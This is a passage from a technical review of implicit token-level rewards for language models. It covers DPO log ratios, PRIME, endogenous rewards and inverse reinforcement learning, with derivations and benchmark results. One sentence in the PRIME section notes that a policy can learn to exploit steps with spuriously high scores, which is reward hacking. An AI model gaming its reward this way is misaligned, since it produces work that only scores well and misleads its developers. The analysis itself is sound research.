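Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, include a figure that suggests the opposite. On a school arithmetic problem, the DPO ratio gives large rewards to line breaks in both the preferred and the rejected answer, but mostly not to key amounts such as "$7" and "$133". They suggest this happens because a token can be probable without being right, and because dividing by a reference model can produce outliers. Neither figure shows how often the scores are sensible.

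Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, tracked the size of the implicit rewards throughout DPO training. The 20% of tokens with the largest scores early in training overlapped only partly with the top 20% at the end. Zhao and colleagues conclude that misplaced scores, such as those on line breaks, reflect an early stage of training. The evidence for this seems weak, because the ranking of tokens has to approach the final ranking as training nears its end, whether or not the final ranking is right.

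They also found that the scores fluctuated most between checkpoints at positions where the reference model was uncertain about the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between uncertainty and fluctuation. If the same is true of a specialist, φ is noisiest where many words could follow, which in fiction is often where the choice of word matters most.

Zhao and colleagues also used the scores in training, giving more weight to tokens with large implicit rewards and updating the weights as the model changed. For one version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the win rate from 40.8% to 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 36.2% to 43.3% on Arena-Hard, two tests of general instruction-following. The score on a third, MT-Bench, fell from 8.2 to 6.9 out of 10. With fixed weights, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose only to 41.2%. The token scores seem to contain usable information, but scores computed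 only once may not contain much.

### Rewards learned from right and wrong answers

In mathematics, checked final answers can replace human preferences. An outcome reward model learns from these answers to score whole solutions. A process reward model scores each step, which gives more guidance but normally requires step labels. One automatic way to get these labels is to have a model finish the solution several times from each step and count how often the final answer is correct. With ten steps and eight attempts per step, this takes 80 extra completions per problem.

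Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid this by writing the outcome reward as a log ratio, as DPO does. They take

r(y) = β log [π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)]

where π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is the frozen model from which it started. They treat σ(r) as the predicted probability that the answer is right. With a label l of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the cross-entropy loss is

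−l log σ(r) − (1 − l) log(1 − σ(r))

Training therefore raises the ratio for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones, and the answers need not come in pairs.

There is much more room to lower the ratio than to raise it. Suppose the reference model solves a problem half the time. Its right answers have a total probability of 0.5, which can at most double, so their log ratio can average no more than 0.69 on fresh samples from the reference model. With β = 0.05, the value that Yuan and colleagues use, that average gives a reward of about 0.03 and a predicted probability of being right of 51%. The log ratio of a wrong answer has no lower limit, because the answer's probability can approach zero. The difference between right and wrong answers must therefore come mostly from the wrong ones, which makes it very important that the training data include them.

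Scores for individual steps then follow from an identity. Take the opening of a solution and imagine all the ways that the reference model might continue it. The opening's probability ratio equals the average ratio of the complete solutions, weighted by how likely the reference model is to write each continuation. This holds because multiplying a continuation's reference probability by its ratio gives its probability under π_θ, and those probabilities sum to one. In symbols,

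β × (sum of the token log ratios so far) = β log (average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference model's continuations)

The running total of the tokens' log ratios is a kind of forecast of the final reward. A step's score is the change in this forecast over the step, which is the sum of the log ratios of the step's tokens.

The exponential makes the forecast give more weight to the best continuations than a plain average would. For a given reward, the forecast approaches the plain average when β is very large and the maximum when β is very small. Yuan and colleagues argue that the plain average tends to underestimate a step's worth and the maximum tends to overestimate it, so a value in between could be more accurate. This is plausible, but the value in between can still be wrong, especially when the model's reward for whole answers is wrong.

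The identity holds for any two language models, including a specialist and its base, and requires no labels. The labels determine whether the forecast quantity is related to correctness.

Yuan and colleagues tested the scores by using them to choose among candidate solutions to problems in the MATH benchmark. Three models each wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions per problem. The scorer rated each solution by its lowest-scoring step and picked the solution with the highest rating. A single solution from these models was right 39.1% of the time on average. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions and each scorer's accuracy when it solved problems itself. NCA and KTO are two other losses that use the same log ratio.

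| Scorer | Accuracy of chosen solutions | Accuracy as a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no further training | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| Trained with DPO | 50.4 | 25.8 |
| Trained with NCA | 49.4 | 35.6 |
| Trained with cross-entropy | 48.4 | 28.6 |
| Trained with KTO | 45.7 | 46.6 |

For comparison, a process reward model trained on automatic step labels reached 47.8, using about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version. The log ratio works well for choosing solutions, at least when the model has learned from both correct and incorrect ones.

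Surprisingly, the last column shows that the best scorers became much worse at solving problems, and the only model that improved as a solver was the worst scorer. Training probably made wrong answers less likely without making right ones more likely. Whatever the cause, a model's ability to write good solutions is a poor guide to whether its log ratio can distinguish them from bad ones. Likewise, the TCER specialist's large gain on writing benchmarks does not establish that φ can distinguish good writing from bad.

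The untrained model in the table scored solutions by its own log-probabilities, with no reference model, and gained 6.7 points over a single solution, compared with 11.3 for the DPO scorer. Yuan and colleagues also found that leaving out the reference model when using the DPO scorer caused no clear loss of accuracy. Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities therefore mattered little for choosing among finished solutions in mathematics. It may matter more in training, where a policy can learn to produce predictable text that would never have appeared among the candidates.

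### Why PRIME keeps updating its reward model

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents PRIME, which uses these scores for reinforcement learning. The policy, reward model and reference model all start as the same SFT model, so the log ratio between the reward and reference models is zero for every token at first, and everything the reward model learns comes from labels gathered during training.

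In each round, the policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the answers. Cui and colleagues discard problems that are too easy or too hard for the policy. They score every token of the remaining solutions with the log ratio, then update the reward model on the same solutions using the cross-entropy loss. Finally, they update the policy with a combination of the token scores and the results of the answer checks.

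Each token gets credit for its own score and for the scores of all later tokens, measured against the average for the policy's other solutions to the problem. This is finer-grained than TCER's shared average, but Wang, Ramnath and colleagues note that adding up imperfect scores amplifies their errors, and that a policy can learn to exploit steps with spuriously high scores.

To test whether the updates were necessary, Cui and colleagues trained a reward model in advance on 500,000 additional solutions and froze it. At first it was highly accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but it became less accurate as the policy's solutions changed. Reward models that kept learning became more accurate. Even with updates, the reward model trained in advance led to a worse policy than a reward model that started from the plain SFT model. They suspect the plain model did better because it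 had learned only from the policy's own solutions.

TCER's frozen pair of models could deteriorate in the same way, and PRIME's remedy is not available for writing, which has no checkable answers.

PRIME raised the average score on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks from 28.8 to 41.0 in 240 steps. Training that rewarded only correct answers reached 36.9 in the same number of steps. PRIME needed 40% as many steps as that training to reach the same success rate on the training problems. With more training, PRIME's average rose to 43.9, ahead of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct at 34.6, although very low coding scores reduce that model's average.

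The benefit depended on the algorithm. The 4.1-point advantage came with RLOO, which compares each solution's reward with the average of the others. With GRPO, the algorithm TCER uses, token scores raised the average by only 1.7 points, from 36.1 to 37.8. All these comparisons kept the reward for correct answers, so they measure what the log ratio adds to a reliable reward, not how well it works alone.

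When Cui and colleagues replaced the frozen reference model in PRIME's denominator with the current policy, the success rate on the training problems stayed about the same. PRIME can tolerate this change because its numerator learns from the labels what to score highly relative to whichever denominator is used. φ cannot adjust in this way, so a different base model would directly change which words count as characteristic of the domain.

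### What later comparisons report

Chen and colleagues tested log ratios without a reward for correct answers. They trained several reward models from Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the same pairs of right and wrong solutions. They then used each one to provide the reward for training a much smaller model with PPO and with REINFORCE. The table gives the small model's average accuracy on the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks, which was 45.3 before reinforcement learning.

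| Reward | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole answer | 46.7 | 48.6 |
| Log ratio trained with cross-entropy | 47.0 | 46.7 |
| Log ratio trained with DPO | 48.0 | 47.6 |
| Q-RM | 52.6 | 53.3 |

The log ratios did slightly better than a single score under PPO and slightly worse under REINFORCE. For the DPO ratio, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in reading comprehension and general instruction-following. Their own method, Q-RM, also scores every token, but it uses a separate output of the reward model rather than its next-token probabilities. These results suggest that token scores can help a lot and that the log ratio is not the best source of them. The log-ratio results call for some caution, though, because developers usually tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

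PRIME does better in a more recent comparison, *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Every method started from the SFT model that Cui and colleagues had used, which averaged 23.3 on the paper's six benchmarks. GRPO with a reward for correct answers reached 33.5, and PRIME reached 36.0. PRIME's lead over GRPO came entirely from mathematics, and it scored about two points lower than GRPO on both coding benchmarks.

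SPRO, which scores tokens by the log ratio between the policy and a reference model, reached 38.4. Wu and colleagues' new method, which divides an existing process reward model's scores among the tokens that most affected them, reached 40.7. They argue that SPRO's ratio only measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not directly whether a step is correct. This objection applies more strongly to φ, because a specialist moves towards whatever its examples contain, while training on checked answers pushes a policy at least somewhat towards correct steps.

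### What carries over to a domain specialist?

The same algebra applies to a specialist and its base model as long as they divide text into the same tokens and have shared support, meaning that neither gives zero probability to a text that the other could write. Language models normally have shared support because they give every token at least a tiny probability. We can therefore describe any such specialist as the best policy for some reward, with the base model as the reference. One such reward is φ itself, summed over the text, with β = 1. Z(x) is then exactly 1, because the sum of π_b × exp(φ) over all texts is the sum of the specialist's probabilities.

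Every specialist is the best policy for some reward. A model fine-tuned on essays full of spelling mistakes, for example, is the best policy for a reward that favours spelling mistakes. The derivation shows only that such a reward exists, so any link to quality has to come from the training data.

| Score | Numerator learns from | Examples of worse text | New labels during reinforcement learning |
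|---|---|---|---|
| DPO ratio | Pairs of answers | Rejected answers | No |
| Implicit process reward | Marked answers | Wrong answers | No |
| PRIME | The policy's own marked answers | Wrong answers | Yes |
| φ | Domain texts | None | No |

Because the specialist is fine-tuned without examples of worse text, a low score doesn't mean that anyone judged the text to be bad. In the fiction example, "said" has a negative φ because the example texts used other words more often. In DPO, by contrast, a word loses probability largely because it appears in rejected answers.

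Rejected answers also help filter out irrelevant features. If both answers in a pair use the same headings, the push to make those headings more probable roughly cancels the push to make them less probable. For any opening words that the two answers share, the pushes cancel exactly. SFT has no rejected answers to provide this cancellation, so layout habits become part of φ. Pairs can reduce this problem, but the line breaks that Chen and colleagues found show that they do not always solve it. SFT can be interpreted as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from good examples, but those examples still include no failures.

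The sign of an implicit reward means something different from the sign of φ. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues point out that DPO often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected answers while widening the gap between them. This is expected when the reference model has already been fine-tuned on the preferred answers, because the average log ratio on the reference model's own text must fall below zero once the policy moves away from that model. A good answer can therefore have a negative implicit reward, and only the comparison with another answer to the same prompt matters. A positive φ can be interpreted on its own, but it indicates only that the text resembles the specialist's.

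The value of β is also unknown. A developer chooses β before DPO training, but nobody chooses one for a specialist, and the strength of the preferences we infer depends on it. If β = 1, the fiction models imply a reader who prefers "murmured" to "said" 81% of the time and "susurrated" to "said" 97% of the time. If β = 0.1, the same models imply preferences of 54% and 58%. On this interpretation, the specialist seldom writes "susurrated" only because the base model rarely wrote it, not because the implied reader dislikes it. That conclusion is hard to believe, and it illustrates how little we can learn about real readers from the derivation.

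The amount of fine-tuning affects the scale of φ, because a specialist trained for longer will usually have moved further from the base model and have larger ratios. GRPO's rescaling would cancel this difference if φ were the only reward, but TCER weighs φ against the specialist's log-probability. The setting k = 3 therefore suits one particular specialist, and a specialist with more or less fine-tuning might need another value.

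The missing β log Z(x) makes scores incomparable across prompts. Suppose a base model writes excellent limericks but poor sonnets, and fine-tuning improves only the sonnets. A mediocre sonnet may then have a higher φ than an excellent limerick, whose probability hardly changed. Filtering a mixed dataset by keeping the texts with the highest φ would therefore be a mistake. GRPO avoids this particular problem because it compares only texts written for the same prompt.

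Averaging the log ratios over tokens brings part of the problem back. When they are summed, as the derivation supports, β log Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels when two answers are compared. Dividing by length makes that term differ between answers of unequal length, so it no longer cancels. Chen and colleagues had the same problem when they defined an answer's reward as an average. Their derivation left a term that depends on the lengths of the two answers and on the value of the prompt, and they replaced it with a constant.

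TCER's gate departs further from the theory because it gives each token's φ a different weight. The gated sum therefore no longer equals the log ratio of the whole text, so the results about DPO's implicit reward do not apply to it directly. Zhao and colleagues call their own objective an approximation because of a similar problem. When the weights vary, the normalising terms at individual positions no longer cancel between two answers, since the answers have different contexts once they diverge.

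## Can a model fine-tuned only on good examples supply a reward?

A model fine-tuned only on good examples can supply a reward, but only if we assume that good writers choose their words for a reason and that we can infer the reason from their choices. Inverse reinforcement learning formalizes this idea. We need the assumption because the specialist's training data contain no bad text to compare with the good.

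### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain given behaviour, here a set of example texts, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that maximises a given reward. Many different rewards would explain the same examples. If every text received a reward of zero, for instance, all texts would be optimal, including the examples.

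The maximum-entropy version narrows the choice of reward. It assumes that the writer maximises reward plus entropy, so variety has some value of its own. It then selects the reward under which the examples beat the best rival policy by the widest margin, counting the rival's entropy as part of its score.

As before, s is the text so far and s′ is the text after adding token a. V(s) now means the most reward plus entropy that a policy can expect from s onwards, and it is zero for a finished text. With the weight on entropy set to 1, the best policy satisfies

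log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

When we add this up over a whole example, the intermediate values cancel:

log π(text | prompt) = total reward of the text − V(prompt)

V(prompt) is the most that the best rival can achieve, so the right-hand side is the margin over that rival. Choosing the reward with the largest margin is therefore the same as choosing the model that gives the examples the highest log-probability, which is what SFT does.

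*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves this by showing that SFT is a special case of IQ-Learn, an inverse reinforcement learning method that searches directly for the long-run value of each token. For a fine-tuned model, the identity becomes log π_SFT = reward + change in value. The paper also proves that the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. But this theorem requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward, and the special case that matches SFT has no penalty, so the theorem does not seem to cover SFT.

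### What the identity assumes about the writers

The identity holds only for writers who pick each word with a probability that grows exponentially with its long-run reward. If the fiction examples use "said" 50% of the time and "murmured" 30%, the identity assigns "said" 0.51 more reward. If a writer opens twice as many stories with the weather as with dialogue, it assigns weather openings 0.69 more reward, even if the habit comes from laziness. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists near-optimal expert demonstrations among the assumptions behind this kind of reward.

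The argument also assumes that one writer with one reward produced all the examples. This is false for a dataset drawn from forums, old novels and model-written answers. The inferred reward then describes the mixture, and a writing habit gets a higher reward just because its source supplied more of the data.

Even for an ideal writer, reward shaping leaves each token's reward undetermined. For example, setting V to zero everywhere makes that reward equal to log π_SFT.

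### The endogenous-reward argument

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, use one particular choice of V. A language model first gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. They read each logit as the token's long-run value and compute V from the logits in each context. The result is

endogenous reward = log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

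This is more general than the endogenous reward in TCER, which leaves out the value terms. Adding a constant to every logit in a context leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes V there, which moves reward between neighbouring tokens. These shifts cancel over a whole answer, and the total is the answer's log-probability plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that answers that occur often in the training data tend to get a higher reward.

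The main theorem compares imitation with reinforcement learning on this reward. Let H be the length of the text and ε the largest gap between the writer's and the model's log-probabilities for any token in any context. An imitator's shortfall in true reward is at most on the order of H²ε, because one odd word can lead to contexts in which the imitator makes further mistakes. Reinforcement learning on this reward lowers the bound to the order of Hε.

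This guarantee is weaker than it looks. The true reward of a token lies between 0 and 1, so no policy can fall short by more than H. The better bound is informative only if ε is below about 1, meaning the model never misjudges any token's probability by more than a factor of about 2.7. A model is unlikely to be that accurate on rare words. A smaller upper bound also does not imply a smaller shortfall.

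The theorem also leaves out variety, because it measures reward without entropy. Suppose the model copies the writer perfectly, so that ε is zero. Training on the endogenous reward then turns it into a policy that always produces the single most probable text, which the theorem does not count as a loss. This is another case of triviality bias, and here it comes from the theory that motivated the reward. If training kept the entropy bonus assumed in the inference, the best policy would be the original model. Any improvement therefore depends on dropping this bonus, which rewards variety.

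The experiments are more encouraging, at least outside writing. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's endogenous reward was right 70.2% of the time. The best of four trained reward models reached 70.1%, and the same Qwen model reached 61.4% when prompted to compare the answers. The endogenous reward's biggest advantage was in chat, where it scored 84.7% and the best trained model scored 71.2%, but it scored below three of the trained models in both mathematics and code. Qwen's developers had trained this model on preferences as well as examples, so the result does not show what next-token prediction achieves alone.

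*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) later tested the endogenous reward from the same Qwen model on prompts that each called for one of four answers in different styles. The reward chose correctly in 61.3% of pairs, against 70.0% for the best trained reward model. On writing prompts it was right in only 56.8%, where chance is 50%. Asking the Qwen model to verify the answers worked better, at 66.8% overall and 62.4% for writing.

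Li, Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own frozen endogenous reward. The model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. In the example they give, the untrained model drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the trained model gives a short solution. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to stop before the output degenerates.

### Entropy or the base model?

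The endogenous reward comes from assuming that the writer values entropy. Maximising entropy is the same as staying close to a uniform distribution, in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. The reward therefore has to account for everything that distinguishes the writer from someone typing tokens at random, including grammar and spelling.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, argue that this comparison is unsuitable for a language model that already knows ordinary language. They replace the entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards the base model. The inferred reward is then β times the log ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability to the base model's, plus value terms. SFT stays the same, because the base model's log-probabilities are constants during fine-tuning.

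So the same examples and the same specialist can give either log π_s or φ, depending on what we think the writer would do without a reward. Endogenous reward is, up to a constant, a log-likelihood ratio with random typing in the denominator. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that constant is about 11.9 per token. Adding it would raise every text's per-token average equally, but in a sum it would turn a penalty on every extra token into a large bonus. Li, Xu and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that all texts have the same length, so their theory doesn't show how to treat length.

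The derivation of φ also has a gap. To arrive at SFT, Wang, Cheng and colleagues measure the distance between writer and policy by total variation, using a formula that holds only for rewards within a bounded range, and log ratios can easily fall outside it. The derivation is therefore better evidence that φ is a reasonable choice of reward than that SFT implicitly optimises it.

They also point out that nothing in SFT keeps the model close to the base. In one of their comparisons, lowering the SFT learning rate raised the win rate after later DPO from 15.6% to 21.5%. This suggests that part of the ratio φ may reflect unnecessary drift during fine-tuning rather than anything distinctive about the examples.

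### φ as the score of an ideal classifier

φ can also be interpreted without assuming anything about what writers want. Suppose SFT fits its data well, so that the specialist gives each text the probability p with which it occurs in the domain. Then φ is the log of a density ratio, which is p divided by the text's probability under the base model.

Now imagine a classifier that receives texts from the two sources in equal numbers and estimates the probability D that each one came from the domain. For a given text, its average loss is proportional to

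−p log D − π_b log(1 − D)

Setting the derivative to zero gives D = p/(p + π_b), so its log odds, log[D/(1 − D)], equal log p − log π_b. *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same argument, which became well known through generative adversarial networks in 2014.

Such a classifier measures how typical a text is of the examples, compared with what the base model writes. We can say exactly when that would equal quality. Suppose an editor samples stories from the base model and keeps each one with a probability a that depends on how good it is. If the editor keeps a fraction A overall, the kept stories have p = π_b × a/A, so

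log p − log π_b = log a − log A

The ratio ranks stories just as the editor would, because the kept stories differ from the base model's stories only by being better. Examples from old novels differ in many other ways, such as period vocabulary and punctuation, and an ideal classifier would use all of these differences.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, trained classifiers of this kind to separate answers by GPT-5.1, which served as the expert, from answers by a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B. The classifiers used eight features of each answer, including its length, its topics, and another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. They scored a random expert answer higher than a random answer from the smaller model 83% of the time for adult readers and 91% for children.

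Wiliński and colleagues then used the classifiers to choose the best of 16 answers from the smaller model. A model judge preferred the chosen answer to a random alternative in only 54% of decided comparisons for adults, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, and 63% for children. As they point out, telling an expert from a model is a different task from ranking answers by the same model. The 16 answers were also often similar, so the classifiers had little to choose between.

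Wiliński and colleagues found the same kind of classifier more useful for training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,000 expert answers, after which it beat the original model in 79.0% of decided comparisons. Reinforcement learning on the classifier's score raised this to 85.8%, whereas using the judge's helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward lowered it to 73.8%. So resemblance to good examples can be a better reward than a judge's scores, at least when the examples come from a much stronger model and probably differ from the policy's answers mainly in quality. They also kept retraining the classifier on the policy's recent answers, whereas φ normally comes from two frozen models.

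Computing the ratio from language models also risks accumulating estimation errors. *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model* (2024) and *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) both warn that estimating two densities separately and then dividing them works poorly for this reason, and both estimate the ratio directly instead. The problem is smaller for φ, because the base model's probabilities are by definition the frequencies of its own text, so only the specialist's probabilities are estimates. But small errors in those estimates still matter for rare words. If "susurrated" follows 0.05% of dialogue in the domain but the specialist gives it 0.2%, its φ should be 1.61 instead of 3.00.

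### Dense-Path REINFORCE

Li, Vu and colleagues turned their identity into a training method called Dense-Path REINFORCE. They took four pretrained models that had not yet learned to follow instructions and fine-tuned each on 100,000 examples from Open-Orca, a dataset with answers written by language models. They also saved a checkpoint halfway through. The reward for each token is

log π_SFT(token | context) − log π_half(token | context)

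where π_half is the halfway checkpoint, so the reference model here is a partly trained specialist and not the base model. The policy starts as the full SFT model and writes one answer to each prompt, using the same prompts as SFT. Each token then gets credit for its own reward plus the rewards of all later tokens, with no discount for distance.

Subtracting one checkpoint's log-probabilities from the other's was meant to remove the incentive for short answers that comes with summing log-probabilities. It was also meant to measure what the model learned in the second half of fine-tuning, and in the experiments it made training less noisy.

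For LLaMA-3.1-8B, GPT-4o preferred the trained policy to the SFT model 60.6% of the time on AlpacaEval, 62.5% on Arena-Hard and 62.7% on prompts from the LIMA dataset. With log π_SFT alone as the reward, the win rates were 49.8%, 46.4% and 46.0%, so training made the model slightly worse. The table gives the average over these three benchmarks for each of the four models, where 50 means a tie with the SFT model.

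| Model | Full method | Same reward, paid at end of text | log π_SFT with value terms | log π_SFT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 61.9 | 59.7 | 59.3 | 47.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.4 | 54.8 | 55.3 | 45.7 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 60.3 | 47.9 | 52.7 | 42.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.1 | 62.7 | 60.6 | 49.2 |

The version in the fourth column has no checkpoint to subtract, according to the formula that Li, Vu and colleagues give, and is essentially the endogenous reward of Li, Xu and colleagues. Its total for a finished answer differs from log π_SFT alone only by a constant for each prompt. According to their proof, the two rewards should produce the same update on average, but the version with value terms beat SFT on every model and the version without them lost. The preference for short answers therefore cannot fully explain the losses in the last column. Noise in the updates may matter as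 much. The proof also requires the values to be exactly zero at the end of a text, and they may not be.

Li, Vu and colleagues also tried other checkpoints as the reference model. Results were best with one from about the middle of fine-tuning and worse with earlier or later ones. They suggest that an early checkpoint inflates the rewards and adds noise, while a late one is so similar to the final model that little signal remains. We can split φ to see what the halfway checkpoint removes:

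φ = (log π_half − log π_b) + (log π_SFT − log π_half)

Dense-Path REINFORCE keeps only the second bracket. For a pretrained model, the first half of fine-tuning probably teaches the general format of an answer, including when to stop. The second half may teach more of the finer choices, although nobody has checked this.

The evidence that individual tokens get sensible rewards is again a single example. In a word problem about overtime pay, Li, Vu and colleagues changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2. The wrong digit got a low reward, while the rewards of most other tokens hardly changed.

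Dense-Path REINFORCE also scored higher on all four models than GSIL, a self-imitation method that uses the same demonstrations. GSIL averaged 58.6 for LLaMA and 56.0 for Mistral. Dividing the probabilities of two language models can evidently work well in practice, despite the warnings about estimating them separately.

### Subtracting the original base model

In *Self-Rewarding PPO*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used φ itself as the reward, with the pretrained model as the reference. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on a large mixture of instruction data, then trained it with PPO on prompts from another dataset, giving the sum of φ over the whole answer as a reward at the end. The average score on four kinds of task rose from 30.0 to 32.4, while continuing SFT instead lowered it to 24.2. On LLaMA3-8B, accuracy at following precise instructions rose from 28.4% to 41.5%, compared with 31.1%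 when the reward came from a model trained on human preferences. But one score for graduate-level science questions fell from 25.7 to 18.3.

A second experiment added 9,000 answers by GPT-4 to the fine-tuning data. Training LLaMA3-8B on φ then raised its plain win rate on AlpacaEval from 14.3% to 23.5%, but its length-adjusted win rate fell from 19.7% to 19.2%. Mistral showed the same pattern, so most of the apparent gain on AlpacaEval may come from longer answers.

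This bias is expected, because φ is positive on average for text that the specialist writes, so its sum tends to grow with length. Subtracting the base model's log-likelihood can therefore turn the bias of log π_s toward short answers into a bias toward long ones.

When Zhang and colleagues instead gave φ as a reward at each token, the answers kept getting longer and their quality fell. Nearly every token received a non-negative reward, and the reward for the token that ends the answer didn't stand out. An answer's total reward is the same either way, so giving the sum at the end leaves the incentive to ramble in place, although they conclude that it removes it. The results probably differ because of how PPO distributes credit. With their settings, PPO passes only part of a reward at the end back to earlier tokens, whereas token-by-token rewards reinforce each extra word immediately.

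### Why does TCER seem to show the opposite?

In TCER's experiments, rewarding log π_s alone improved the specialist and the gated φ alone made it worse. In Dense-Path REINFORCE, log π_s alone did harm and the log ratio alone helped. The two methods differ in several ways at once:

| Difference | TCER | Dense-Path REINFORCE | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token rewards | Averaged | Summed | Indirect |
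| Reference model | Model before fine-tuning | Halfway checkpoint | Tested only in Dense-Path REINFORCE |
| Credit | Same for every token | From each token onwards | Tested only in Dense-Path REINFORCE |
| Ratio when used alone | Gated | Ungated | Untested |
| Starting point and task | Chat model, long writing | Pretrained models, instructions | Untested |

Averaging over tokens probably explains much of the difference for log π_s. A 20-token answer whose tokens average −0.6 sums to −12, and a 200-token answer whose tokens average −0.4 sums to −80, so a summed reward strongly favours the short answer, while an averaged reward favours the long one. He and colleagues saw both effects in mathematics, where rewarding the product of the probabilities shortened answers and rewarding the average led to repetition. An averaged log π_s could therefore help a writing model for a while before the text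 becomes too predictable. But nobody has trained the same specialist on both versions of the reward, and the puzzling column in the table above suggests that length doesn't explain all of the difference.

The gate may explain more of the difference for φ. Suppose fine-tuning raises one word's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 and another's from 0.001 to 0.005. Their φ values are 0.59 and 1.61, a ratio of less than 3 to 1. TCER's gate reduces them to 0.006 and 1.59, a ratio of about 270 to 1. When Wang, Hou and colleagues removed the endogenous term, the remaining reward was close to zero for the words the specialist has learned best, so its failure is weak evidence about the plain ratio. The gate is not the only possible cause, though, since the plain ratio also gives zero to a blunder that is equally unlikely under both models.

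The choice of reference model could matter too. Dense-Path REINFORCE worked better with a halfway checkpoint as the reference than with an earlier one, and TCER subtracts the original model, the earliest possible reference. Zhang and colleagues also subtracted the original model but still improved on SFT. Their original model was a pretrained one, and the examples differed from its text partly because they answered the question at all. TCER started from a chat model that could already answer questions, so more of its φ may reflect style or the layout of the dataset's plans. By the classifier argument, this would make φ a worse measure of quality, but no experiment has directly compared the two kinds of base model.

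Token-level credit is a weaker explanation. Giving the whole reward at the end lowered Dense-Path REINFORCE's scores by only 1.4 to 2.6 points on three of the four models, and those models still beat SFT. Mistral's score dropped 12.4 points and fell below the SFT model's, so token-level credit can matter a lot for some models. It could also matter a lot for writing tasks, since TCER spreads one score over as many as 8,000 tokens. Training TCER's specialist on the ungated φ, once summed and once averaged, would test the two most plausible explanations without changing anything else.

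## What kind of model does training on the ratio produce?

Suppose the reward is only φ, with a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the base model. The best policy then has an exact formula, which depends on the weight of φ relative to the penalty. If the weights are equal, the best policy is the specialist itself, so perfect training would only recreate a model the developer already has. A smaller weight on φ gives a compromise between the base model and the specialist, while a larger weight exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed.

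### The best policy for a given weight

Let λ be the weight on φ. The objective is

λ × (average of φ) − KL(policy ‖ base model)

This is the usual objective with β = 1/λ, so the best policy has the same exponential form as in DPO, with the base model's probability multiplied by exp(λφ). Since exp(φ) is π_s/π_b, this means

π(y) ∝ π_b(y) × [π_s(y)/π_b(y)]^λ

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the total is one".

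The table applies the formula to the fiction example, treating each word as a complete text. The last column gives the entropy, which measures variety.

| λ | said | replied | murmured | susurrated | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.0001 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.614 | 0.206 | 0.180 | 0.0005 | 0.94 |
| 1 (specialist) | 0.500 | 0.198 | 0.300 | 0.002 | 1.04 |
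| 1.25 | 0.435 | 0.187 | 0.374 | 0.004 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.239 | 0.131 | 0.603 | 0.027 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.331 | 0.654 | 0.72 |

Below λ = 1, the policy interpolates between the two models' log-probabilities, so "replied" can be slightly more likely at λ = 0.5 than under either model. Above λ = 1, it extrapolates. Mild extrapolation looks harmless here, since at λ = 1.25 "murmured" gains most of the probability that "said" loses and variety rises slightly. "Murmured" becomes the most likely word at about λ = 1.36, and "susurrated" overtakes it at about λ = 3.64. With no penalty, λ is in effect infinite and the policy always writes "susurrated", the word with the highest φ.

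A developer can see roughly what the formula produces without training a model. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses the same kind of reweighting while generating text, with a preference-trained model in the numerator and its SFT starting point in the denominator. This requires running both models for every token.

### Why the optimum at λ = 1 is the specialist

We can rewrite the average of φ under any policy by adding and subtracting the policy's own log-probability:

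average of φ = KL(policy ‖ base model) − KL(policy ‖ specialist)

φ therefore pays the policy for moving away from the base model and charges it for moving away from the specialist. If we subtract a penalty of KL(policy ‖ base model), the first term cancels and only −KL(policy ‖ specialist) remains. Its highest value is zero, which the policy reaches when it is identical to the specialist. The endogenous reward differs because it leaves a penalty on entropy, which drives the policy towards a single predictable text. With φ and an equal penalty, the specialist's variety survives.

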